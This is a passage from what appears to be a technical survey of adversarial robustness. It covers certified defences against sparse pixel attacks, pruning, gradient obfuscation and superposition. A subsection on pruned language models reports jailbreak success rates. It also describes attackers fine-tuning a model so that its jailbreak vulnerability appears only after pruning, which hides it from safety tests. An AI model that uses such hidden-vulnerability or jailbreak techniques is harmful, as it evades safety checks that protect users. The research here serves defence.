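If each sample keeps 50 of 1,000 features at random and an attacker alters 10 of the 1,000, a sample misses every altered feature with probability about 0.597, so $\Delta$ is about 0.403. In a two-class problem, the top class then needs a vote share above about 0.903.

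A model that relies on one particular feature receives it in only 5% of the samples and has to guess in the other 95%. If it guesses by coin flip, the correct class gets 52.5% of the votes on average, far below the required share. If it always guesses the same class, that class wins every vote by a safe margin, but the model mislabels every input from the other class. The model therefore cannot reach the required share for the correct label in both classes.

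The result changes when features are redundant, so that any one of 32 is enough to identify the class. About 81% of the samples contain at least one of those features, and the model classifies these samples correctly. If it guesses by coin flip on the rest, the correct class gets about 90.6% of the votes, just enough to certify the prediction against 10 altered features.

A smaller $k$ keeps fewer features, which lowers $\Delta$ but leaves the base classifier with less evidence. On MNIST, keeping 5 of the 784 pixels gave only 32% accuracy. Keeping 45 gave 96.7%, with a median guarantee of 8 pixels, meaning that at least half of all test images provably kept their correct label when 8 pixels were changed. Keeping 100 raised accuracy to 98.8% but lowered the median to 4. On CIFAR-10, the best median was 7 pixels, and accuracy fell from 93% for the unprotected network to 78%. On ImageNet, the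 median was 16 of about 50,000 pixels, and accuracy fell from 76% to 61%.

Levine and Feizi also ran a sparse attack on their MNIST classifier, which had to change a median of 31 pixels. In earlier tests, the same attack needed 9 pixels to fool an ordinary network and 4 to fool one trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On MNIST, then, training a classifier against dense attacks may have made it easier to fool with sparse ones, though the two networks may also have differed in other ways. This counts against the more reassuring CIFAR-10 comparison, where SparseFool had to change about twice as many pixels after such training.

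### Feature partition aggregation

Random sampling gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability, 95% in most of Levine and Feizi's tests. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this by dividing the features into separate groups and training one submodel on each group. The submodels then vote. An altered feature can affect only the submodel that uses it. At worst, that submodel switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction therefore withstands changes to

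$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{winner's votes} - \text{runner-up's votes}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

features, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, one first subtracts 1 from the gap.) When 25 submodels vote 20 to 5, the gap is 15 and the certificate covers 7 altered features. Seven switched votes leave the winner ahead by 13 to 12, and an eighth reverses the result.

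If only one feature is informative, 24 of the 25 submodels can do no better than chance. Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude that the guarantees are largest when every submodel performs well and the information is divided equally among them. For images, they gave each submodel pixels at regular intervals across the picture. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, so each submodel gets something like a coarse copy of the image. This division raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points over a random one.

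Dividing the features can reduce accuracy even when they are all informative. If the label depends on whether two features agree, and those features are in different groups, no submodel can learn the rule.

The table compares the method with a later version of randomized ablation that has a tighter analysis. It gives the median number of features each method certified, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. For the two numerical tasks, a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 °C of the true temperature or within 15% of the true house price.

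| Dataset | Features | Randomized ablation | Feature partition aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 10 (64.7%) | 13 (62.4%) |
| MNIST | 784 pixels | 10 (93.1%) | 12 (87.2%) |
| Weather | 128 | 1 (75.2%) | 4 (76.1%) |
| House prices | 352 | 1 (67.2%) | 3 (65.5%) |

The partition guarantee is also broader, because it still holds if the attacker has altered the same features throughout the training data. On images, the partition method certified more pixels but lost some accuracy. At 10 pixels, the median for randomized ablation, the partition method was nevertheless more accurate on both image datasets. The certificates are small for the two tabular datasets, perhaps because distinct measurements are less redundant than pixels.

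The method also makes a model harder to inspect. Its best CIFAR-10 result used 115 separate networks, so anyone explaining why the model chose a label has to account for every network's vote.

### Proofs for ordinary networks

Ablation and partitioning both replace the original model with a vote. Proving that an ordinary network withstands sparse attacks is harder because an attacker could change so many different combinations of features. For example, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels in an MNIST image.

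Verifiers bound the network's margin from below with a linear function so that they don't have to check every combination of pixels. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) compute the exact worst case for that function, which is the sum of the $t$ largest reductions that single pixels can cause, where $t$ is the number of pixels the attacker may change. A simpler approximation multiplies the largest reduction by $t$. If four pixels can lower the function's value by 5, 1, 1 and 1, an attacker who changes three of them can lower it by 7, but the approximation gives 15. If each pixel can lower it by 2, both methods give 6. The approximation therefore overestimates the most when a few pixels dominate, but even the exact sum is higher in the first example than in the second. Using the exact sum sped up the best verifier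 of the time by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07 on its hardest benchmarks.

The newest of these tools, *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, November 2026), groups possible attacks by which pixels they change. It computes a bound for each group and subdivides only the groups whose bound is too loose. Deng and colleagues tested it on 11 small networks that classify digits or clothing, with 100 images each. After they excluded misclassified images and images with a known five-pixel attack, 740 of the 1,100 cases remained. FocusBranch proved 641 of them robust to any change of five pixels, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool. With six pixels, it proved 367 of 646 cases robust. Colour photographs are harder, and on CIFAR-10 Deng and colleagues tried only three-pixel attacks on ten images. FocusBranch proved robustness in four of the five cases that remained.

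On the nine digit-recognition networks in this test, the proofs covered 64% of all images when five pixels could change and 38% when six could, so the median certificate was five pixels. Feature partition aggregation reached 12 pixels on the same dataset, but its accuracy was 87%, compared with 94% to 100% for these networks. Five of the nine networks had also been trained against sparse attacks.

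### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one input, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in its definition. A median of 12 pixels on a test set guarantees nothing about the next image until someone runs the procedure on that image. A certificate also shows only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

A certificate also covers only the budget of changes it was computed for. That budget can combine several kinds of change, but the limit on each must then be smaller. In a test on census records, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) let an attacker alter some categorical fields, such as occupation, and also shift the numerical ones. The method could certify over 30% of predictions against numerical changes of $\ell_2$ size 1.9 when no categorical fields changed, but none beyond size 0.75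 when two did. A budget can also count changes to something other than input features, such as the named concepts that some models base their predictions on.

Smoothing guarantees only the result of the vote, so a developer who deploys the base classifier alone, perhaps because 10,000 evaluations per prediction are too slow, loses the guarantee. Smoothing certificates also tend to understate robustness. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified robustness to a median of 8 changed pixels, while the attack they tried had to change 31. The true limit lies somewhere in between.

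### Whether legible circuits make proofs easier

The methods so far don't require understanding how a network reaches its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests whether that understanding can shorten a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They found from the weights that each network gives much more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets, relative to the others, by about 3.4.

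They used this description to prove lower limits on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The crudest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy (99.92% on average) but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A second proof splits the network into its three main paths. The way these paths combine ensures that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, each containing at most three different numbers. Checking only those simpler sequences takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. Proofs that use the whole description take roughly a sixteenth as many operations as the second proof, but the best of them guarantees only about 70% accuracy.

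In these networks, the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on one internal direction, which represents the number's size and is about 600 times as strong as the next strongest. Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees the more this direction dominated.

The remaining directions caused most of the difficulty. Each has a tiny effect, but unless we know how the effects combine, a proof has to allow for the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately, the worst-case error became so large that the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that larger networks would have the same problem, since small errors could build up across many layers.

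A guarantee of average accuracy is also weak protection against an attacker. A network guaranteed to be at least 95.3% accurate could still fail on nearly 800,000 of the possible inputs, and an attacker needs to find only one. The method may be more useful for testing explanations, as in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), because an inaccurate explanation of the network leads to a weaker guarantee.

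One can also prove that a small circuit behaves like the full network. Researchers usually check this on a sample of inputs, as Elimadi did with GPT-2 Small, but the match may break down on inputs close to the ones they tried. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove the match for every input in a neighbourhood. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input, and a verifier checks that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. To find the circuit, their algorithm starts from the full network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the match.

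On four image datasets, all the proved circuits matched the network throughout the neighbourhood, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that the same algorithm found by testing samples did. The proved circuits were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons on MNIST compared with 12.6 for the sample-based ones. But even on these small networks, finding a proved circuit took about ten minutes on MNIST and 50 minutes on CIFAR-10, while sampling took less than a second.

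The guarantee does not make the network robust, because an attack can fool the network and the circuit in the same way. In principle, one could prove robustness by also showing that the circuit's top class always leads by more than $2\delta$, since the network could then never change its answer within the neighbourhood. The verifier would still have to analyse the full network to establish that the circuit matches it.

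## Pruned connections and sparse activations

Removing connections from a network makes it easier to verify, as the MNIST proofs showed, but not necessarily harder to fool. The pruned network may also use as many input features as before, as the hundred-thermometer alarm showed. Likewise, a layer in which 90% of the units output zero can pass on information from every pixel. The dual-norm argument concerns how the output depends on the input, so it has no direct implications for a network with missing connections or inactive units.

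Most tests of this question date from 2018 to 2020 and used small image classifiers. Stronger attacks have since overturned some of the most promising results.

### Moderate and heavy pruning

In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Guo, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then pruned them in rounds, each time setting the smallest third of the remaining weights to zero and retraining the rest. The attacker could read the model's parameters and made small, dense changes to the image.

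For linear classifiers, the results matched the theory. Pruning raised accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, for which the sum of the absolute weights matters, but did not help against $\ell_2$ attacks. Guo and colleagues proved that the average $\ell_2$ change needed to fool a two-class linear model is

$$r_2 = \frac{t}{2}\cdot\frac{w\cdot(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})}{\|w\|_2},$$

where $t$ is the model's accuracy, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes. This distance is largest when the weights point along the difference between the two averages, and setting weights to zero will not usually bring them closer to that direction.

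In networks with hidden layers, however, moderate pruning increased robustness to both kinds of attack, while heavy pruning reduced it. Robustness could drop sharply while accuracy on ordinary images was still high, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have missed the drop.

Guo and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they added an $\ell_1$ penalty on activations to make them sparse. The table shows those results for two MNIST networks, then compares published networks before and after very heavy pruning. For activations, the share of zeros refers to the units that feed the final layer.

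| Network | What is sparse | Share of zeros | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack | Average $\ell_2$ change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | Activations | 45% | 29% | 1.32 |
| | | 76% | 40% | 1.59 |
| | | 95% | 21% | 1.14 |
| LeNet-5 | Activations | 51% | 74% | 2.78 |
| | | 98% | 77% | 3.17 |
| | | 99.6% | 67% | 2.08 |
| LeNet-300-100 | Connections | 0% | 27% | 1.39 |
| | | 98% | 38% | 1.11 |
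| LeNet-5 | Connections | 0% | 79% | 2.72 |
| | | 99% | 68% | 1.74 |

The best level of sparsity varied between networks, so no single percentage separates moderate from heavy pruning. The $\ell_\infty$ figures come from a single-step attack, which is weak by later standards. Guo and colleagues did not test sparse attacks, where a loss of redundancy would matter most.

They cite two other 2018 studies, *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* and *Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation*, that reached opposite conclusions about pruning.

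### Why a smaller bound is weak evidence

Guo and colleagues also proved a theorem about pruned networks. It concerns the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ near a given input $x$. They assumed that pruning removes each connection in layer $j$ independently with probability $\alpha_j$, and showed that on average

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le c\,\big(1-\eta(\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{d-1};x)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the number of layers, $c$ depends on the size of the unpruned weights, and $\eta$ grows as pruning removes more connections. More pruning therefore gives a smaller bound on the network's sensitivity. In the experiments, however, pruning always removed the smallest weights rather than random ones.

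The proof also gives little reason to expect a useful network to become more robust. In the published outline, the reduction comes from the chance that every unit in the last hidden layer is off, in which case neither the image nor any change to it can affect the output. At ordinary levels of pruning, the proof guarantees only a tiny probability of this. Suppose 300 units feed into a unit, each is off with probability one half, and pruning removes each connection with probability 0.9. The chance that nothing reaches the unit is $0.95^{300}$, or about one in five million, and this would have to happen to every unit in the layer. The theorem is therefore unlikely to explain the gains in the experiments.

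More generally, such bounds are often far too large, so a smaller one does not show that a network has become more robust. Consider a network with the score

$$f(x) = \max(x_1,0) - \max(10x_2,0) + \max(9x_2,0)$$

and the input $(1,0)$, which scores 1. The two large connections nearly cancel, so raising $x_2$ by one unit lowers the score by only 1, and the smallest successful $\ell_2$ attack has size 0.71. Now remove the connection with weight 9. Multiplying the $\ell_2$ sizes of the two layers' weights gives a bound on $L$, and this bound falls from 23.4 to 17.4. But nothing cancels the weight of 10 any more, and an attack of size 0.10 is enough.

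### Pruning networks trained against attacks

A developer who wants robustness can combine pruning with adversarial training. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained networks against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 8/255, pruned them in one step, and then repeated the adversarial training. The table shows accuracy under a 100-step attack when they removed the smallest weights across the whole network.

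| Network and dataset | Unpruned | 30% removed | 60% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.4% | 46.6% | 49.6% | 47.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 44.7% | 44.2% | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| DenseNet-BC, CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 42.9% | 36.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 14.4% | 15.8% | 16.1% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet-121, Tiny-ImageNet | 19.7% | 20.5% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that sparse weights improve robustness. Their figures better support the weaker claim that one can often remove more than half of the weights with little loss of robustness. Only ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet improved steadily. The pruned networks also had an extra round of adversarial training, which may account for some of the gains.

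In another experiment, Wang and colleagues started a large network from the weights of a pruned one and trained it against attacks. It became more robust than a large network trained from scratch. Missing connections cannot explain this, because the final network was not pruned. They point to weights closer to zero, which would fit the linear theory because it depends on the size of the weights rather than the number of zeros itself.

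They also mention methods that prune during adversarial training instead of afterwards, including one that Ye and colleagues published in 2019. All the attacks in the table were dense, so these results don't show how pruning affects resistance to attacks that change only a few pixels.

### Keeping only the largest coefficients of an image

Another approach makes the network's input sparse and leaves its connections unchanged. An image can be written as a sum of simple patterns called wavelets, each covering a small area, and most of the coefficients are close to zero. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) proposed a sparsifying front end that computes all $N$ coefficients, keeps the $K$ largest, sets the others to zero and turns the result back into an image for the classifier. The front end chooses which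 coefficients to keep for each image, whereas sparse PCA uses the same components for every image.

The analysis treats the weights of a linear classifier as random, with average absolute value $\mu$. Without the front end, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ moves the score by about $\varepsilon\mu N$, an average of $\varepsilon\mu$ for each of the $N$ coefficients. If the front end keeps only $K$ coefficients, the attack moves the score by about $\varepsilon\mu K$, which is $K/N$ as much. Keeping 2% of the coefficients therefore removes about 98% of the attack's effect on the score.

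That holds for an attacker who ignores the front end, but an attacker who knows about it can put the whole change into the coefficients the front end will keep. The effect then shrinks by a factor of order $K\,\mathrm{polylog}(N)/N$, where $\mathrm{polylog}(N)$ is some power of the logarithm of $N$. This weaker guarantee also requires each wavelet to be concentrated in a small part of the image.

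Both results assume that the attack doesn't change which coefficients are the largest. If $\psi_k$ is the list of pixel values in wavelet $k$, the attack can move that wavelet's coefficient by at most $\varepsilon\|\psi_k\|_1$. A kept coefficient could fall by this much while a discarded one rises by as much, so the choice is safe if the smallest kept coefficient is larger than

$$2\varepsilon\max_k\|\psi_k\|_1.$$

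Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, tested the defence on MNIST. For a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, they kept 2% of the coefficients and used attacks of size 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a network that recognized all ten digits, they kept 3.5% and used attacks of size 0.2 on the same scale.

| Classifier and attack | Accuracy without front end | Accuracy with front end |
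|---|---|---|
| Linear, attacker ignores the front end | 0.25% | 98.4% |
| Linear, attacker knows about the front end | 0.25% | 95.4% |
| Network, one-step attack | 42% | 85% |
| Network, repeated steps and 100 restarts | 5% | 61% |

With no defence, the network's accuracy was 42% under the one-step attack and 5% under the strongest one, so the one-step figures in the pruning experiments may also be far too high. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), an earlier paper by the same group, reported 84% accuracy with the front end, even under a larger attack, because that attack also took only one step.

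For the strongest attack, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried three ways of computing gradients through the front end and reported the result of the most damaging one. The 61% figure is therefore more credible than one from an attack that ignores the defence, but it applies only to $\ell_\infty$ attacks on simple images. An $\ell_2$ attack cut the network's accuracy to below 1%, although 94% of the altered images exceeded the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.2.

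A sparse attack can create large coefficients that the front end keeps. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas designed a related front end in 2018 to defend against $\ell_0$ attacks. It was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

### Silencing hidden units

Two other defences made the hidden layers sparse each time the network classified an image. Both looked effective until researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

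Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, silenced units at random. They argued from game theory that a defender should be unpredictable when the attacker knows the defender's strategy. In each layer, the method draws units $r$ times with replacement, favouring those with large activations, and sets every unit it never draws to zero. A unit with a share $p$ of the layer's total absolute activation survives with probability

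$$1-(1-p)^r.$$

The method divides each surviving activation by its probability of surviving, which keeps its average the same. For example, a unit with a $p = 0.1$ chance of being picked on each of ten draws survives 65% of the time, so the method multiplies its activation by 1.54 when it survives.

Stochastic activation pruning requires no retraining. When Dhillon and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy rose by almost 8 percentage points under one-step attacks that could change each colour value by 16 or 32 out of 255. Most of their tests used one-step attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used an attack with repeated steps and averaged the gradient over ten random runs before each step. They also fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. Their $\ell_\infty$ attack of size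 0.031, or about 8/255, reduced accuracy to zero against the defence without adversarial training.

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) uses a deterministic rule that keeps the $k$ largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The output can therefore jump when one unit replaces another in the top $k$. Suppose $k = 1$, two units have activations 5.00 and 4.99, and the next layer gives them weights 1 and −1. The output is 5. If the second activation rises by 0.02, it becomes the largest, and the output jumps to −5.01.

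The jumps were deliberate, because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. Without adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 network that kept a tenth of its activations retained 13.1% accuracy under the most damaging of several attacks, while a standard network retained none. With adversarial training, the sparse network retained 50.7% and the standard network 43.6%. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth approximation that would let an attacker recover useful gradients, and they expected the errors of any such approximation to build up from layer to layer.

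Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence by averaging, at each step, the gradients at 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Keeping only the largest activations had therefore destroyed most of the benefit of adversarial training, probably because the attacks used in training relied on the same misleading gradients and so produced weak adversarial examples.

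### How a defence can hide gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defences that make gradients useless without making the network robust. The process goes as follows:

1. The developer adds an operation that makes the output jump, vary at random or barely respond to tiny changes.
2. The gradient now describes only a tiny region or a single random run, or it is close to zero.
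3. An attacker follows this gradient, makes no steady progress and gives up.
4. The developer counts the image as robust, although misclassified versions of it still lie within the attacker's budget.
5. An attacker with a better guide than the local gradient finds one of those versions.

For example, suppose a classifier decides by the sign of $x - 0.5$, and the developer rounds this score to two decimal places. The rounded score has zero slope almost everywhere, so a gradient attack that starts at $x = 0.6$ stays there. But lowering $x$ by slightly more than 0.1 still changes the decision, as it did before the rounding.

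An attacker can average the gradient over several runs if the operation is random, or over nearby inputs if its output jumps. The attacker can also run the real network to get its output but replace the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

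They also listed five warning signs, any of which suggests that the attack is at fault: one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it, random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, a larger budget doesn't help the attacker, and even an unlimited budget fails on some images. But the absence of these signs proves little. As Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), some defences hide gradients without showing any of the signs.

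Removing connections introduces no jumps or randomness, so there is less reason to suspect hidden gradients in the pruning experiments. But Guo and colleagues supported their results partly with CLEVER, a score that estimates, without running an attack, how large an input change a network can withstand. Hidden gradients can make this estimate too high, according to a survey by Bai, Luo and Zhao (2020), *Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*.

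### Pruned language models

Developers prune language models to save memory and computation, especially on small devices. The main concern is jailbreaks, prompts written to get harmful answers that a model would normally refuse to give. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that pruning makes jailbreaks easier. According to the paper, harmful and harmless prompts produce clearly different activations in the full model. Pruning makes those activations more similar, so the pruned model fails to detect some harmful requests.

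The effect also depends on which weights the developer removes. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes a method that removes weights associated with unsafe behaviour. Before pruning, four automated jailbreak methods succeeded against Mistral-7B between 45.7% and 54.0% of the time. Afterwards, their success rates were 0.67% (AutoDAN), 13.5% (TAP), 17.5% (GCG) and 21.8% (PAIR). Another defence, Goal, did better against GCG (0%) and TAP (4.3%). These results show that careful pruning can make a model harder to jailbreak, but not that models with fewer weights are generally safer. The method also removes weights from a finished model, whereas developers train weight-sparse transformers to have few connections.

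An attacker can also use pruning to hide a vulnerability from safety tests run on the full model. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) shows that an attacker can fine-tune a model so that it resists jailbreaks in its full form but becomes much easier to jailbreak once a user prunes it.

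## Overlapping internal features as a source of weakness

Some research suggests that adversarial examples exist partly because of how a network arranges its internal features. If the features' directions are all at right angles to each other, changing one feature does not affect how the network measures the rest. If the directions overlap, an attacker can shift the network's measurement of an important feature by changing many unimportant ones. A model with cleanly separated features should therefore be easier to interpret and harder to attack.

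The argument is about overlap, and a model can have less overlap without having fewer features. A layer with two dimensions cannot represent three features without overlap, but a layer with a thousand dimensions can do so for a thousand features.

### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose feature $i$ is present in an input to degree $a_i$, and the network represents it by a direction $v_i$ of length 1. The layer's activations are then the sum of $a_i v_i$ over all features. To measure feature $j$, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with $v_j$, which gives

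$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The second term is called interference. It vanishes for every input only if the directions are at right angles.

An image classifier with only two dimensions for four classes might place them like compass points, with cat east, dog north, ship west and truck south. Ship points the opposite way from cat, so evidence for a ship counts against a cat, and likewise for truck and dog. The table shows an image of a cat before and after an attack that moves each piece of evidence by 0.06.

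| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Score before | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.70 | −0.50 |
| Evidence after | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Score after | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.58 | −0.62 |

The image still contains more evidence for a cat than for a dog, but the classifier now labels it a dog. Half of the attack's effect came from ship and truck, which are irrelevant to whether the image shows a cat or a dog. If the classifier had four dimensions, each score could equal the evidence for its class. An attacker could then change the label only by making the evidence for a dog exceed the evidence for a cat, which would change the correct label too.

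Networks can tolerate overlap because most features are absent from most inputs. An image that contains only a cat, for example, causes no confusion. A network can also subtract a small constant from each measurement and set negative results to zero, which removes mild interference. Both protections work for typical inputs, but an attacker can choose combinations of features that ordinary data never contain.

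Overlap does not always cause errors, however, because the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Suppose three classes have directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, so that all three overlap. Each class's score is $1.5a_i - 0.5(a_1 + a_2 + a_3)$, where $a_i$ is the evidence for class $i$. The subtracted term is the same for every class, so the class with the most evidence still has the highest score.

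### How small changes add up

With more features, the overlaps can be tiny and still add up. Suppose a layer has 400 dimensions and 400 features, each with a dimension to itself. The network adds one more feature, which decides the output, and gives it a direction with 0.05 in every dimension. That direction has length 1 and a dot product of only 0.05 with each of the others. Raising any one of the other features by 0.1 moves the measurement of the deciding feature by 0.005, which is negligible. Raising all 400 by 0.1 moves it by 2.

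The dual norms from the linear case show which attackers benefit from overlap. The measurement is a weighted sum with weight 1 on the deciding feature and 0.05 on each of the other 400. These weights have an $\ell_1$ norm of 21, an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.41 and a largest entry of 1. Without overlap, all three would be 1. So overlap makes the measurement 21 times as sensitive to a small shift in every feature and about 1.41 times as sensitive to an $\ell_2$ change. Overlap does not help an attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget, whose best target is still the deciding feature.

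These budgets apply to internal features, but an attacker usually edits pixels or words. Changing one pixel may slightly affect many internal features, so a sparse change to the input can cause a dense change inside the network.

### Experiments on small networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

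$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

A network with two dimensions stored only the two most important of five features when every feature was present in every input. It stored more of them when features were rare, which caused some interference between them.

Elhage and colleagues then attacked similar networks with $\ell_2$ changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradients helped little because most output units were at zero, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature directly from the weights. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. This relationship is plausible because, for any arrangement of $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the weights behind each measurement averages at least $n/m$. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant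 to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack and whether training networks to resist attacks reduces superposition. They trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying how often each feature occurred. Rarer features led to more superposition, which generally made the networks easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs, as in the compass example, where each feature interferes with only one other. In the reverse test, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, interference was on average about twice as strong in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

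Making features rarer also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, hide the effect, because fewer output units respond when fewer features are present. Some adversarially trained networks were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

### Predicting the attack

In both of those studies, an attack succeeded to the extent that it made the reconstruction worse. Stevinson and colleagues instead built a classification task in which they could recompute the correct label after every attack. Each of $k$ classes has several inputs that count as evidence for it, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network uses a matrix $W_e$ to compress all the inputs into $m$ dimensions, called the bottleneck, and then computes each class's score from a list of weights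 $w_c$. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions have to overlap.

The network is linear, so the most damaging $\ell_2$ change is easy to derive. To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$, the attacker should choose

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

The attack therefore changes each input in proportion to how far that input's direction points from $s$ towards $t$. In the compass example, all four classes align equally strongly with the line from cat to dog, so the attack moved all four by the same amount.

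Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by following the gradient in repeated steps. The cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions, it was about zero. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change large enough to alter the network's output also altered the correct answer.

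The theory also explains why an attack made for one network may fool another. If two networks have the same angles between their class directions, the same change to the input is the most effective attack on both, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the angles through the training data. When inputs for different classes occurred independently, each network learned its own arrangement and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

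### From toy models to image classifiers

Evidence from realistic networks is less direct because nobody has a complete list of their features. Gorton and Lewis measured overlap indirectly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), reasoning that an SAE should reconstruct activations less accurately when they contain more overlapping features. On ImageNet classifiers of one design, ResNet18, SAEs with the same number of active features reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of normally trained ones. Adversarial images also activated more SAE features than ordinary images did. In the last group of layers, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

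This fits the theory, but reconstruction error is a rough measure of overlap. Adversarial training might confine the activations to fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in these networks, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the networks more robust.

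Stevinson and colleagues did control the bottleneck in image classifiers, by narrowing the layer just before the class scores. They checked whether attacks disturbed the scores of uninvolved classes in the pattern that the overlaps predicted. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was 0.89. With ten dimensions, it fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded, mostly by moving the scores of the original and target classes. The experiment therefore shows that attacks exploit overlap when it is there but can also work without much of it. Stevinson and colleagues likewise say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

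Features can overlap even without an explicit bottleneck. In classifiers with 384 dimensions, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Smaller weights should make a linear model harder to attack, but in a deep network weight decay may also push features closer together.

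### When adversarial training adds features

If overlap causes vulnerability, one might expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it can do the opposite. They trained an SAE on each layer and calculated each SAE feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

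$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

$F$ is 4 if four features have equal shares, but about 1.2 if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. Dividing $F$ by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition. A value above 1 means that features must share dimensions.

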